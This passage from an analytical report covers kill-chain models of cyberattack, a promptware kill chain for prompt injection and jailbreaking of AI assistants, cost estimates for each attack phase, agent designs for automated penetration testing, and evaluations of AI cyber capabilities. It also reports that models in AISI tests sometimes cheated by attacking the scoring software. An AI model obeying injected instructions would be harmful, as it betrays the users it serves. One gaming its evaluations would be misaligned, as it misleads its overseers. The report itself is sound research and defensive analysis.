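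The stable number of tactics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts tend to sort new events into the categories they already have. In *Cybersecurity in practice*, Muller (2024) studied security organisations between 2018 and 2023 through observation, interviews and documents. Muller argues that the kill chain's predetermined categories shape what practitioners recognise as a threat and how they respond, and that this way of thinking largely stays the same while the technology changes. If so, the model could remain in use long after it stopped fitting the attacks well.

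A more serious difficulty arises when the attacker works through an AI agent the organisation already trusts. Suppose Marta's firm gives an AI assistant access to its email, calendar and design files. An outsider sends a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them when it reads the document. This attack, called a prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably distinguish instructions from the material they are supposed to process. The outsider needs no backdoor or stolen password, and may not need lateral movement, because the assistant can already open the design files.

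This attack skips much of the chain, and the assistant's activity may look as ordinary as Hanssen's. But the outsider still has to deliver the instructions, get the assistant to act on them and receive the drawings somewhere. The firm can interrupt the attack by limiting what the assistant may read from strangers, which files it may open and where it may send them. Lockheed Martin similarly restricted authenticated users in the SecurID period. The seven phases are a poor guide to such an attack because of the access the firm has granted, which would help a slow attacker as much as a fast one.

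### Kill chains for attacks on AI systems

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate model for attacks that use "promptware", meaning inputs that behave like malicious software by manipulating a language model inside an application. The input may be text, an image or a sound recording. The term excludes attacks that exploit ordinary software flaws in an AI application, since those do not work through the language model.

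Their chain also has seven stages, but the names and the order differ from those of 2011:

1. Initial access, in which the attacker's instructions reach the model, for example through a calendar invitation.
2. Privilege escalation, in which the instructions overcome the model's training or rules against harmful actions. This is better known as jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance.
4. Persistence, for which the attacker plants instructions in the application's memory or in the data it retrieves.
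5. Command and control.
6. Lateral movement to other applications or users.
7. Actions on objective, such as stealing data or making unauthorised transactions.

Reconnaissance comes third in the new model because the injected prompt carries it out from inside the application, whereas a conventional intruder studies the target before breaking in. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge from the start that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, a point that critics had to raise about the original kill chain.

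Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents from about three years. Early attacks involved three stages (initial access, privilege escalation and the final action), and recent ones involved five. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many attacks passed through at least four stages, with at least 21 in its abstract and at least 15 in its introduction. Either figure is a reason not to rely only on a filter against prompt injection. The researchers chose well-known cases, some of them demonstrations, so the figures don't show how common such attacks are.

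In a promptware attack, the attacker subverts an AI system. When an intruder instead uses an AI agent to explore an ordinary network, the AI is the attacker's tool, and the 2011 phases or ATT&CK still describe the attack. The two can occur together, for example if an attacker's agent writes the instructions that take over Marta's assistant. They are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. "Privilege escalation" in ATT&CK means gaining higher-level permissions on a computer system, while in the promptware model it means getting a language model to do something it would otherwise refuse. An AI agent's success at the first therefore does not show how easily an attacker could achieve the second.

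## Expert estimates of what each phase costs an attacker

Malone's time estimates suggested that research and software development take up most of an elaborate attack, but they came from one practitioner and covered only the work after entry. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted to find out where AI would save attackers the most. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), they collected estimates for all seven phases from ten experts.

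One argument is that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could drastically cut the cost of phases that used to need time and rare skill. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, which has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. If AI does much of that work, more groups can afford such attacks, even if AI never invents a new kind of attack.

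### The four stages of the framework

Rodriguez and colleagues want to price the same set of typical cyberattacks repeatedly as AI improves, the way statisticians measure inflation by repricing a fixed basket of goods.

They first chose seven types of attack, using incident databases and about 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks. The types are phishing, malicious software, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic), interception of other people's communications, zero-day attacks, and two common ways of attacking websites. They favoured attacks that were frequent, severe and likely to benefit from AI. Because of the last criterion, the selection probably overstates how much AI helps attackers in general.

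In the second stage, they look for bottlenecks, the phases that are hardest for attackers. In phishing, these include gathering information about the target and preparing the harmful attachment or link. In the third stage, they design tests of whether AI makes those phases easier. A test can measure how long the AI takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the work against many targets.

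The fourth stage combines the test results into a "cost differential score" for each AI model. Rodriguez and colleagues reported success rates on 50 challenges and a colour-coded chart of potential savings, but did not express the score in dollars. Three of the researchers, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, explain in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (2025) that the purpose is to help defenders decide which defences to build first.

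### Pricing thirteen famous attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues checked their bottlenecks against thirteen attacks since 2010 that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. Two were attacks on critical infrastructure, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Three were destructive or ransomware attacks, four were espionage campaigns and four were large data breaches, including the one at Target.

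Ten of Google's offensive security experts, whose job is to think and work like attackers, each studied two of the attacks. They estimated what each phase would require of a median-skilled Google security expert repeating it without AI tools. This common standard keeps differences in the original attackers' skill from affecting the comparison. The experts gave ranges for days of work and direct expenses such as hardware, and also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need.

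Seven attacks had two reviewers, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. The other six had one reviewer and anonymous comments from a second expert. The researchers then converted the days of work into money at a salary of $500,000 and calculated each phase's share of the total. They called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. An equal split among seven phases would give each about 14%, so a bottleneck can cost less than the average phase.

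| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% (11.0% without SolarWinds) | $525,000 ($16,500 without SolarWinds) |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
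| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they must be averages over all thirteen attacks. At the survey's salary, the estimated cost of weaponization equals about five months of one expert's work, and that of installation equals about four days. In the data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases than in the other attacks.

In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, intruders hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network management software. The two averages for actions on objectives imply that this phase accounts for about 97% of the estimated cost of repeating the attack. That fits Engel's complaint that too much of the work falls in the model's last phase, but the other twelve attacks do not follow this pattern.

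The estimates also depend on where experts draw the boundaries between phases. Writing the code that sabotages a specialised machine could count as weaponization, because attackers do it in advance. Malone's expanded model places the same work after entry, among the steps against the target system. An expert who follows Malone would move much of the cost of an attack like Stuxnet from the first row of the table to the third.

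The survey has other weaknesses. All the experts worked for one company and may share its habits and assumptions. Nearly half the attacks had a single main reviewer, and the published averages come without ranges, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. The attacks were all famous successes, so the estimates leave out what groups spend on failed attempts. The experts also read detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done in each phase. The original attackers had to work out those steps themselves, so their reconnaissance probably cost more than the experts estimated.

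The salary affects the dollar amounts more than each phase's share of the total, because a single rate for all labour changes every phase's labour cost in proportion. It also affects the balance between labour and equipment, because equipment prices may not change with salaries. A criminal group that pays its programmers $50,000 a year has a tenth of the estimated labour cost but may pay the same for servers, so AI that replaces labour would save it a smaller part of its budget.

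### How far the total could fall

If AI made weaponization and reconnaissance free and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost about 55% less, or a factor of 2.2. Excluding SolarWinds from the average, the saving would be about 60%, or a factor of 2.5. These figures are upper limits on the saving from automating the two phases, because attackers would still have to pay for the AI and check its work. If AI only halved the cost of both phases, the total would fall by 28%.

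To cut an attacker's total cost tenfold, AI would have to eliminate the cost of the five most expensive phases. "Collapse" therefore better describes the effect of an AI system that handles nearly the whole chain than the effect of one that only writes malicious software.

An average can hide large differences between attacks. If weaponization made up 90% of one attack's cost, making it free would cut that attack's cost by 90%. The averages of percentages also give cheap and expensive attacks equal weight. If the dollar averages also cover all thirteen attacks, making weaponization and reconnaissance free would cut the combined cost by only 30%, because the last phase of SolarWinds accounts for more than half of it.

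### Which savings would change attackers' behaviour

An expensive phase is not necessarily the one most worth automating. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a game theory study, an attack is worthwhile when *b*(1 − *p*) > *c*, where *b* is the reward from a successful attack, *p* is the probability that the defender detects and blocks it, and *c* is the cost of the attack.

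For example, if an attack costs $200,000 and would bring in $300,000, a defender who blocks more than a third of such attacks makes them unprofitable. If AI lowers the cost by 55%, to $90,000, the defender has to block more than 70%. If the attack cost only $15,000 to begin with, the same percentage saving raises the share the defender has to block from 95% to about 98%. Cheaper phases therefore matter most for attacks that were barely worthwhile before. This calculation is harder to apply to spies and saboteurs, whose rewards are not mainly financial.

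Defenders can also raise *c*. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes judging decoy systems both by whether they detect an attack and by how they change the balance between the attacker's costs and the defender's. An AI agent that can search a network cheaply might still waste a lot of effort on false leads.

Repetition changes which phase is worth automating. Hutchins and colleagues observed that groups reuse their backdoors, so one weapon may serve many attacks. Suppose a weapon costs $200,000 and researching each victim costs $5,000. An attacker with one victim spends nearly all the money on the weapon, but researching a hundred victims costs $500,000, so automating the research then saves more. The survey covered the cost of only one repetition of each attack, so it could not capture such savings. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses more on repetition and argues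 that AI removes the human bottleneck on launching attacks. That matters especially when many targets become available at once, for example after someone publishes a large batch of stolen passwords.

But lower costs do not guarantee more attacks. In the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of added risk. The reasons given included the danger of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure, neither of which cheap software removes. These reasons came from a language model that the researchers had instructed to play security specialists.

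### Which expensive phases AI can take over

A phase may be expensive because it requires work that AI does well, such as writing code, or because it requires something AI cannot supply. Malone's saboteurs often needed a copy of the target system in their own laboratory, which an AI model does not provide by programming quickly. In the tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, the AI model did best at staying hidden. That skill mostly helps with installation and command and control, the two cheapest phases in the survey.

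Google has since estimated the cost of each phase and, separately, the proportion of it that AI could foreseeably automate. To do this, the company went through more than ten major attacks with one or two specialists each, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report's account of this work does not give the proportions. The report also shows that in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard single-skill challenges but none of 13 that simulated complete attacks, so skill at individual bottlenecks was not enough for a whole attack.

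Murray and colleagues asked how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success at each step. In their models, AI appeared to help most with three ATT&CK tactics: execution (running hostile code), impact (disrupting or destroying systems) and initial access. These do not include weaponization and reconnaissance, the most expensive phases in Google's survey. Both rankings could be right. A capable group with enough time can usually build its weapon, so AI mainly saves it labour, whereas a deceptive email may fail however much the group spends on it.

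These estimates are even less certain than Google's. Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The simulated experts supplied the figures for the other scenarios. Where both groups assessed the same scenario, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. One human expert seems to have overlooked the stated figure for attackers without AI, and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third as large.

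Estimates for separate phases can also go wrong when researchers combine them. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the chances of success at each phase for an AI-assisted takeover of a company's network and got 8.4%. They also estimated the overall chance at 60%, based on tests of the AI model Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for safely testing multi-step attacks. Modest errors at each phase are enough to produce this gap, since over seven phases an overall chance of 8.4% corresponds to an average success rate of about 70% per phase, and 60% corresponds to about 93%. Anterola and colleagues used the test result in their main calculations and left the discrepancy as an open question. Errors in Google's survey do not compound like this because costs are added, not multiplied.

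### Kill chains in developers' safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the forum's members, who include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, handle cyberattacks in these frameworks. It advises developers to lay out the steps of an attack, using the kill chain or ATT&CK, and to state their assumptions about the attacker's skills and resources. It says they should then identify the steps that are hardest for the attacker and concentrate their safeguards there.

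The forum also recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model has abilities that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. It lists five such abilities: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malicious software, gaining higher privileges inside a network, and independently attacking a well-defended target. The first three broadly match reconnaissance and weaponization, the most expensive phases in Google's survey.

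OpenAI's "High" threshold comes closest to the argument that automation collapses the cost of an attack. A model meets this threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Meta instead names particular outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a company network secured according to best practice.

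Most of the frameworks focus on attackers with little skill, and the forum acknowledges that they generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups. Google's survey is a poor guide to unskilled attackers because its questions covered what a professional would need to repeat some of the most serious attacks on record. A novice may be unable to build the weapon however much they spend, and AI could make an attack possible for them. A 36% share of a professional's costs does not measure that effect.

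Google DeepMind uses its phase-by-phase estimates to interpret test results and judge how well its safeguards work. Its critical threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", is reached when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Crossing a lower "alert threshold" means that a model may be approaching that point. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold by solving 11 challenges, but it failed at all 13 complete attacks, so Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical threshold.

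Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may release a model at the critical level only after its developers present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the safeguards are sufficient, and its own governance body accepts the remaining risk. The framework measures added harm against a world without generative AI, much as the survey asked for costs without AI tools, but it does not specify how much cheaper an attack must become before a model counts as critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes several of the latest changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. For cyberattacks, Google employs the experts who estimated the costs, runs the main tests and decides whether its own model has reached the critical level.

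## Research agents that divide an attack by phase

Gemini 3 Pro was skilled at single steps but did not complete a full attack. Academic researchers had found the same gap in earlier models, and many tried to close it by dividing an attack among several components, each with a narrower job. Their experiments gave conflicting results on how much this helps.

### Scripted attacks for testing defences

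Automation of the later phases is older than language models. Some organisations employ red teams, which attack a network with its owner's permission to test its defences. Red teams are expensive, and their tests are hard to repeat exactly. *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2016) described a program developed at MITRE that did part of a red team's work. The program started with an intruder already inside the network and used an automated planner to choose a way through it. MITRE's researchers used it to find vulnerabilities and to train defenders.

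The same line of research produced Caldera, an open-source platform for adversary emulation, which means imitating the methods of a particular kind of attacker. According to Apache Caldera's *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform*, security teams build a profile of a threat and run it in their own network to see where they are vulnerable. Each action in Caldera corresponds to an ATT&CK technique.

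*Bounty Hunter* (2025) counts more than 1,700 actions in Caldera but notes that the platform covers only what happens after the initial compromise. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) explains that Caldera leaves out some techniques, especially for initial access, to prevent misuse. In that study, the missing steps were carried out by hand. Caldera also tends to repeat the same sequence of actions from run to run, so defenders who train with it regularly soon learn what to expect.

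Scripts are also fragile, because a command that works on one machine may fail on another with a different version of the operating system. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) uses language models to turn written threat reports into Caldera profiles, and warns that one early failure can invalidate every later stage. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) ran Caldera in ten simulated networks. It captured none of the data or machines they had set as goals, and it frequently attacked the computer it was running from.

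### Models that lost track

Language models promised more flexibility, but they had trouble managing a long attack. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, whose solutions they had broken down into 182 sub-tasks. The models were good at single steps, such as using a testing tool, interpreting its output and suggesting what to try next. As the conversation grew longer, however, they lost track of earlier discoveries and concentrated on whatever had come up most recently, neglecting other ways into the machine.

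Deng and colleagues organised their system, PentestGPT, like a human testing team. One module keeps an overview, like a lead tester. Another works out the details of each sub-task, like a junior tester, and a third condenses long outputs. PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone and 228.6% more than GPT-3.5. It also solved four of ten challenges on the training platform HackTheBox, where using the model cost $131.50 in total.

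To produce these results, a person entered the commands that PentestGPT recommended, so the system assisted with attacks but did not automate them. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points out that the system's developer also carried out some steps independently in a published demonstration, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the human operator.

In *AutoAttacker*, Xu, Stokes and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove the human operator. They focused mainly on the "hands-on-keyboard" work that follows a break-in, because earlier research on language models had concentrated on deceptive emails and malicious software. Their system has separate modules for summarising, planning and choosing the next action, and it stores completed tasks for reuse. GPT-4 could take in only 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at a time, so the system could not show it the full history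 of an attack at every step.

With GPT-4 at its least random setting, AutoAttacker completed all 14 tasks in a simulated company network. With GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, it failed most of them. The scaffold was the same each time, so the difference in results came from the strength of the model. The tasks represented different stages of an attack, and completing each one separately is easier than completing every stage in sequence without a failure.

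Researchers also divide the work because a narrow task can be checked. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) reports that a single agent often produced a plausible early plan but could not improve it without an outside check. The study's divided system includes a component that tests each result before the other components rely on it. The study used capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises solved by finding a hidden string. With GPT-5, the divided system's success rate was 28 percentage points higher than a single agent's in cryptography and 36 points higher in reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. The time needed for reverse engineering fell from about an hour to less than half an hour.

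### Planning in kill-chain steps

PentestGPT and AutoAttacker divide the work mostly by function, into planning, acting and summarising. Incalmo, built by Singer and colleagues, divides it by phase. The model plans using five tasks taken from the kill chain and ATT&CK: scanning, lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, searching for information, and exfiltration. Conventional software then carries out each task.

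Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo in 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some based on real breaches, including the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. They gave it five attempts at each network and counted it as a success if any attempt captured at least one important machine or set of data. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. The best earlier approach, in which the same model wrote its own low-level commands, succeeded in three. Incalmo's successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

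The criterion was generous, and Incalmo captured everything of value in only nine of the networks. The networks contained only known flaws, and nobody was defending them.

The researchers then tested the system with parts removed or replaced. Without the five high-level tasks, none of ten language models succeeded in any of ten networks. When language models rather than conventional software carried out all five tasks, the attack failed in all three networks tested. When a model took over only one task, the attack could still succeed, depending on the task. Incalmo's success is therefore much stronger evidence that the models of the time could choose the next phase than that they could do the work within each phase.

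*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) instead used conventional software for planning and left other work to the model. On 20 tasks, this improved efficiency and consistency more than giving the model extra reference material or having it maintain a structured plan. Both studies found that a language model did better when conventional software did part of its work, although they differ on which part.

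Incalmo did much worse outside the laboratory. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran it on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's consent. It stalled early in reconnaissance and found nothing. They attributed this to its rigid task plan.

The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, has no fixed list of phases. A supervisor creates a new sub-agent for whatever task comes up, and a separate component checks the findings. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points for the number, difficulty and severity of the flaws it found, compared with 38.6 and 19.4 for the same model in two simpler scaffolds. Every participant, human or AI, had an ordinary student account, so the test did not require them to break in without credentials.

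ARTEMIS's advantage nearly disappeared on short exercises. It solved 48.6% of a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and GPT-5 in a simpler scaffold solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They had not expected much benefit, because their system improves planning over long periods and does not add to the model's knowledge. The small difference is hard to reconcile with the large gains in *When LLMs Team Up*, though the two studies used different exercises and scaffolds.

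*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) supports the distinction between short tasks and networks. It presents a successor to PentestGPT and tests its parts separately with GPT-5.2. Better tools raised the score on a set of website challenges from 54 to 68, but the system still captured only two machines in a simulated company network. Adding better planning raised the website score to 77 and the number of machines to three, which is consistent with the distinction, although one additional machine is slim evidence.

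*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) covers reconnaissance, exploitation and exfiltration against web systems. It reports success in 84.3% of attempts, compared with 48.6% and 18.6% for two other systems. The lower figure is for PentestGPT, which was almost three years old by then. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) divides the work between a planner and an executor, but assumes that the attacker is already inside the network.

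### The case against dividing

When an attack is divided among components, information gets lost as one hands work to another. Peng, Li and colleagues (*Hackers or Hallucinators?*, 2026) read the records of more than 1,500 test runs and found several examples. In one system, the executor, the component that carries out the plan, reported so little about its failures that the planner assigned nearly the same task again. In another, three planners gave the same executor conflicting advice.

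Phases also overlap, as critics of the 2011 model had long complained. An intruder who gains new privileges often has to return to reconnaissance, which a system that only moves forward through the phases cannot do. Some newer systems allow a return to earlier phases, but this helps only if the planner identifies when one is needed. All three networks on which Incalmo failed required one scan from outside and another from inside. The language model did not seem to account for the same scan giving different results from a different place.

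The original reason for dividing the work, a shortage of memory, is also becoming weaker. Peng and colleagues note that stronger models have partly overcome this shortage, and that more researchers now build single-agent systems. PentestGPT's successor is described by its makers as a single agent, although one part still summarises for another.

Peng and colleagues compared 13 published systems on 22 website challenges, using the same language model in every system. They ran each challenge twice and gave more points for harder ones, up to a total of 130. They also tested two AI coding assistants that weren't designed for attacks, giving them only simple instructions.

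The coding assistants scored 72 and 69 points, more than nine of the 13 specialised systems. VulnBot, which works in stages of reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, scored 27, and PentestGPT, modified to run without a person, scored 18. The highest score, 88, however, came from a system with several agents. After an initial exploration, its agents pursued different suspected flaws at the same time, which Peng and colleagues consider closer to several single agents working in parallel than to a team.

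These scores do not isolate the effect of dividing the work, because the 13 systems also differ in their tools, memory and reference material. A challenge confined to one website also has few phases to divide, since it involves no lateral movement through a company's network.

In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They kept the instructions, tools and budget for each run the same and changed only how the agents worked together. Each of the 20 targets had one vulnerability, and a run counted as a success only if the system found it and proved it was real. They completed 600 runs with three language models.

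| Arrangement | Success rate | Cost per proven finding |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents working independently | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Planner, then specialist, then validator | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Two branches under a coordinator | 51.7% | $0.155 |

The chain of planner, specialist and validator most resembles a division by phase, and it did worst, partly because the planner was designed to pass on only its first guess. The validator could confirm or reject that guess but not suggest another, whereas the single agent could work through its whole list. The result is therefore as much evidence against committing early to one guess as against specialisation.

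Three independent agents did best, with at least one succeeding 64.2% of the time. If each had a 50.8% chance of success and their failures were unrelated, that figure would be about 88%, so the agents must often have failed on the same targets. The type of target affected success more than the arrangement of agents did. Success rates were 74.3% for websites and 25.3% for compiled programs, a gap of 49 points, compared with 27.5 points between the best and worst arrangements.

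Extra agents also cost money. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites Anthropic's figure that its multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent. However, the cost does not always rise. Peng and colleagues found that on hard challenges, single agents used more tokens per model call than most divided systems did, because each call included the whole history.

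The strongest evidence for dividing the work comes from attacks on whole networks, which neither of these two comparisons tested. But Incalmo's advantage came partly from conventional software, and ARTEMIS does not divide its work by phase. None of these experiments isolates the effect of dividing a long attack by phase.

### Phases that researchers favour and neglect

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents for attack and defence, published between January 2023 and March 2026. Seventeen of the papers deal with reconnaissance and 14 with initial access. Only three deal with gaining higher privileges, two with lateral movement and two with exfiltration.

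The review classifies 14 papers as full "end-to-end" penetration tests, the same 14 that it lists under initial access. Two of them include lateral movement, and one includes exfiltration. An end-to-end attack in this literature therefore usually runs from the first scan to a foothold on one machine, and stops before most of the work that Engel and Malone placed after entry.

The review's categories for penetration testing leave out installation and command and control altogether. They also leave out delivery to a person, such as the email to Marta, because these agents mostly attack services they can reach directly. Six papers cover exploit generation, which is part of weaponization, the most expensive phase in Google's survey. One of them describes HPTSA, in which a planner assigns work to specialised agents. According to Nie and colleagues, it did 4.3 times as well as single agents on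 14 real zero-days.

The available test targets help explain the imbalance. Researchers can download a single vulnerable machine or website, whereas a realistic company network takes much more work to build. Only three of the 21 test sets that Peng and colleagues list involve attacks across several machines. Caldera has almost the opposite coverage, with hundreds of actions for use inside a network and very little for getting in. A defender who wants to rehearse a whole intrusion still has to combine tools or, like the researchers who emulated attacks on industrial systems, do part of it by hand.

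## Tests of AI on single phases

AI companies and governments test new models mostly on small, self-contained targets, usually with capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a string of text, called a flag, behind a deliberate weakness. A model that returns the flag has normally found and exploited the weakness, so software can score the attempt automatically.

This design isolates one skill by removing the rest of the attack. To test reverse engineering, for example, a tester can give the model a compiled program, without its source code, that reveals the flag only when it receives the right input. The model does not have to choose a victim, get past a mail filter or avoid detection.

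Models sometimes take a shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it checked tried this at least sometimes. AISI staff therefore review the records of attempts before publishing scores, according to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

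### Matching skills to phases

For their tests at Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues listed the techniques covered by their 50 challenges, grouped by the seven phases. Matching techniques to phases depends on judgement. They placed attacks on internet-facing applications under weaponization, although running such an attack belongs to exploitation in the 2011 model. Under delivery, they listed intercepting other people's traffic but not sending deceptive emails.

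An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. This result provides a baseline for early 2025. The model could issue 30 commands per challenge, and it is unlikely to have seen the solutions in training because the challenges were not public. Its success rate was 40% for operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% for developing malicious software, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. These rates are for skills, and one skill, such as operational security, can serve several phases.

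Each of these percentages is based on a small number of challenges. If each of the 50 challenges counted towards only one skill, only one split fits the published figures: six solved out of 15 for operational security, three of 10 for malicious software, one of nine for reconnaissance and one of 16 for exploitation. One more success in reconnaissance or exploitation would have doubled the score for that skill.

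Many failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model mistyped commands, used options that did not exist and repeated small variations of an approach that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that it did better at operational security because those challenges required fewer long sequences of exact commands. If so, the ranking of skills partly reflects how accurately the model could write commands.

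### Scores since early 2025

By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could solve nearly all of Google DeepMind's hard single-skill challenges. That month, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest capture-the-flag competitions, ahead of 93% of human entrants. The teams that finished immediately above and below it were ranked third and seventh in the world.

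AISI sorts its own tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. The lowest level suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. "Apprentice" tasks call for roughly one to three years in the field, "practitioner" tasks three to ten, and "expert" tasks more than ten. According to AISI, models reached apprentice level in 2023 and began to complete expert tasks in 2025.

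In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A year earlier, no model had completed any of them. In a later comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and two other recent models 52.4% and 48.6% (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

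The difference between the two leading models is within the margin of error. All four scores are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded three more times than Mythos Preview in 105 attempts. Mythos Preview's score differed by more than that gap between the two reports.

Models that anyone can download are a few months behind the best closed models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker who lacks access to the best models may therefore not have to wait long for similar skills, and the developer of a downloadable model cannot monitor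 its users or withdraw it.

### Measuring skill in human working time

Success rates are hard to compare over time because testers keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones. AISI therefore also uses each model's success rates to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

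In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about an hour and a half at the faster rate and to 45 minutes at the slower one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

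The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Results on general software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

The larger problem is that the tasks are now too short. To find the length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, testers need tasks on which it often fails. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

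The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps results comparable with those of older models, but it also lowers scores. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The published figures therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same models.

### Harder tests of finding and exploiting flaws

OpenAI stopped using its capture-the-flag set when it tested GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the set had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview that spring, it likewise knew of no public test of exploit development hard enough for the model.

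Two harder public tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared soon afterwards. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit for each stage from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the leading American models completed the last stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it for none, although it earned 32% through partial credit (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

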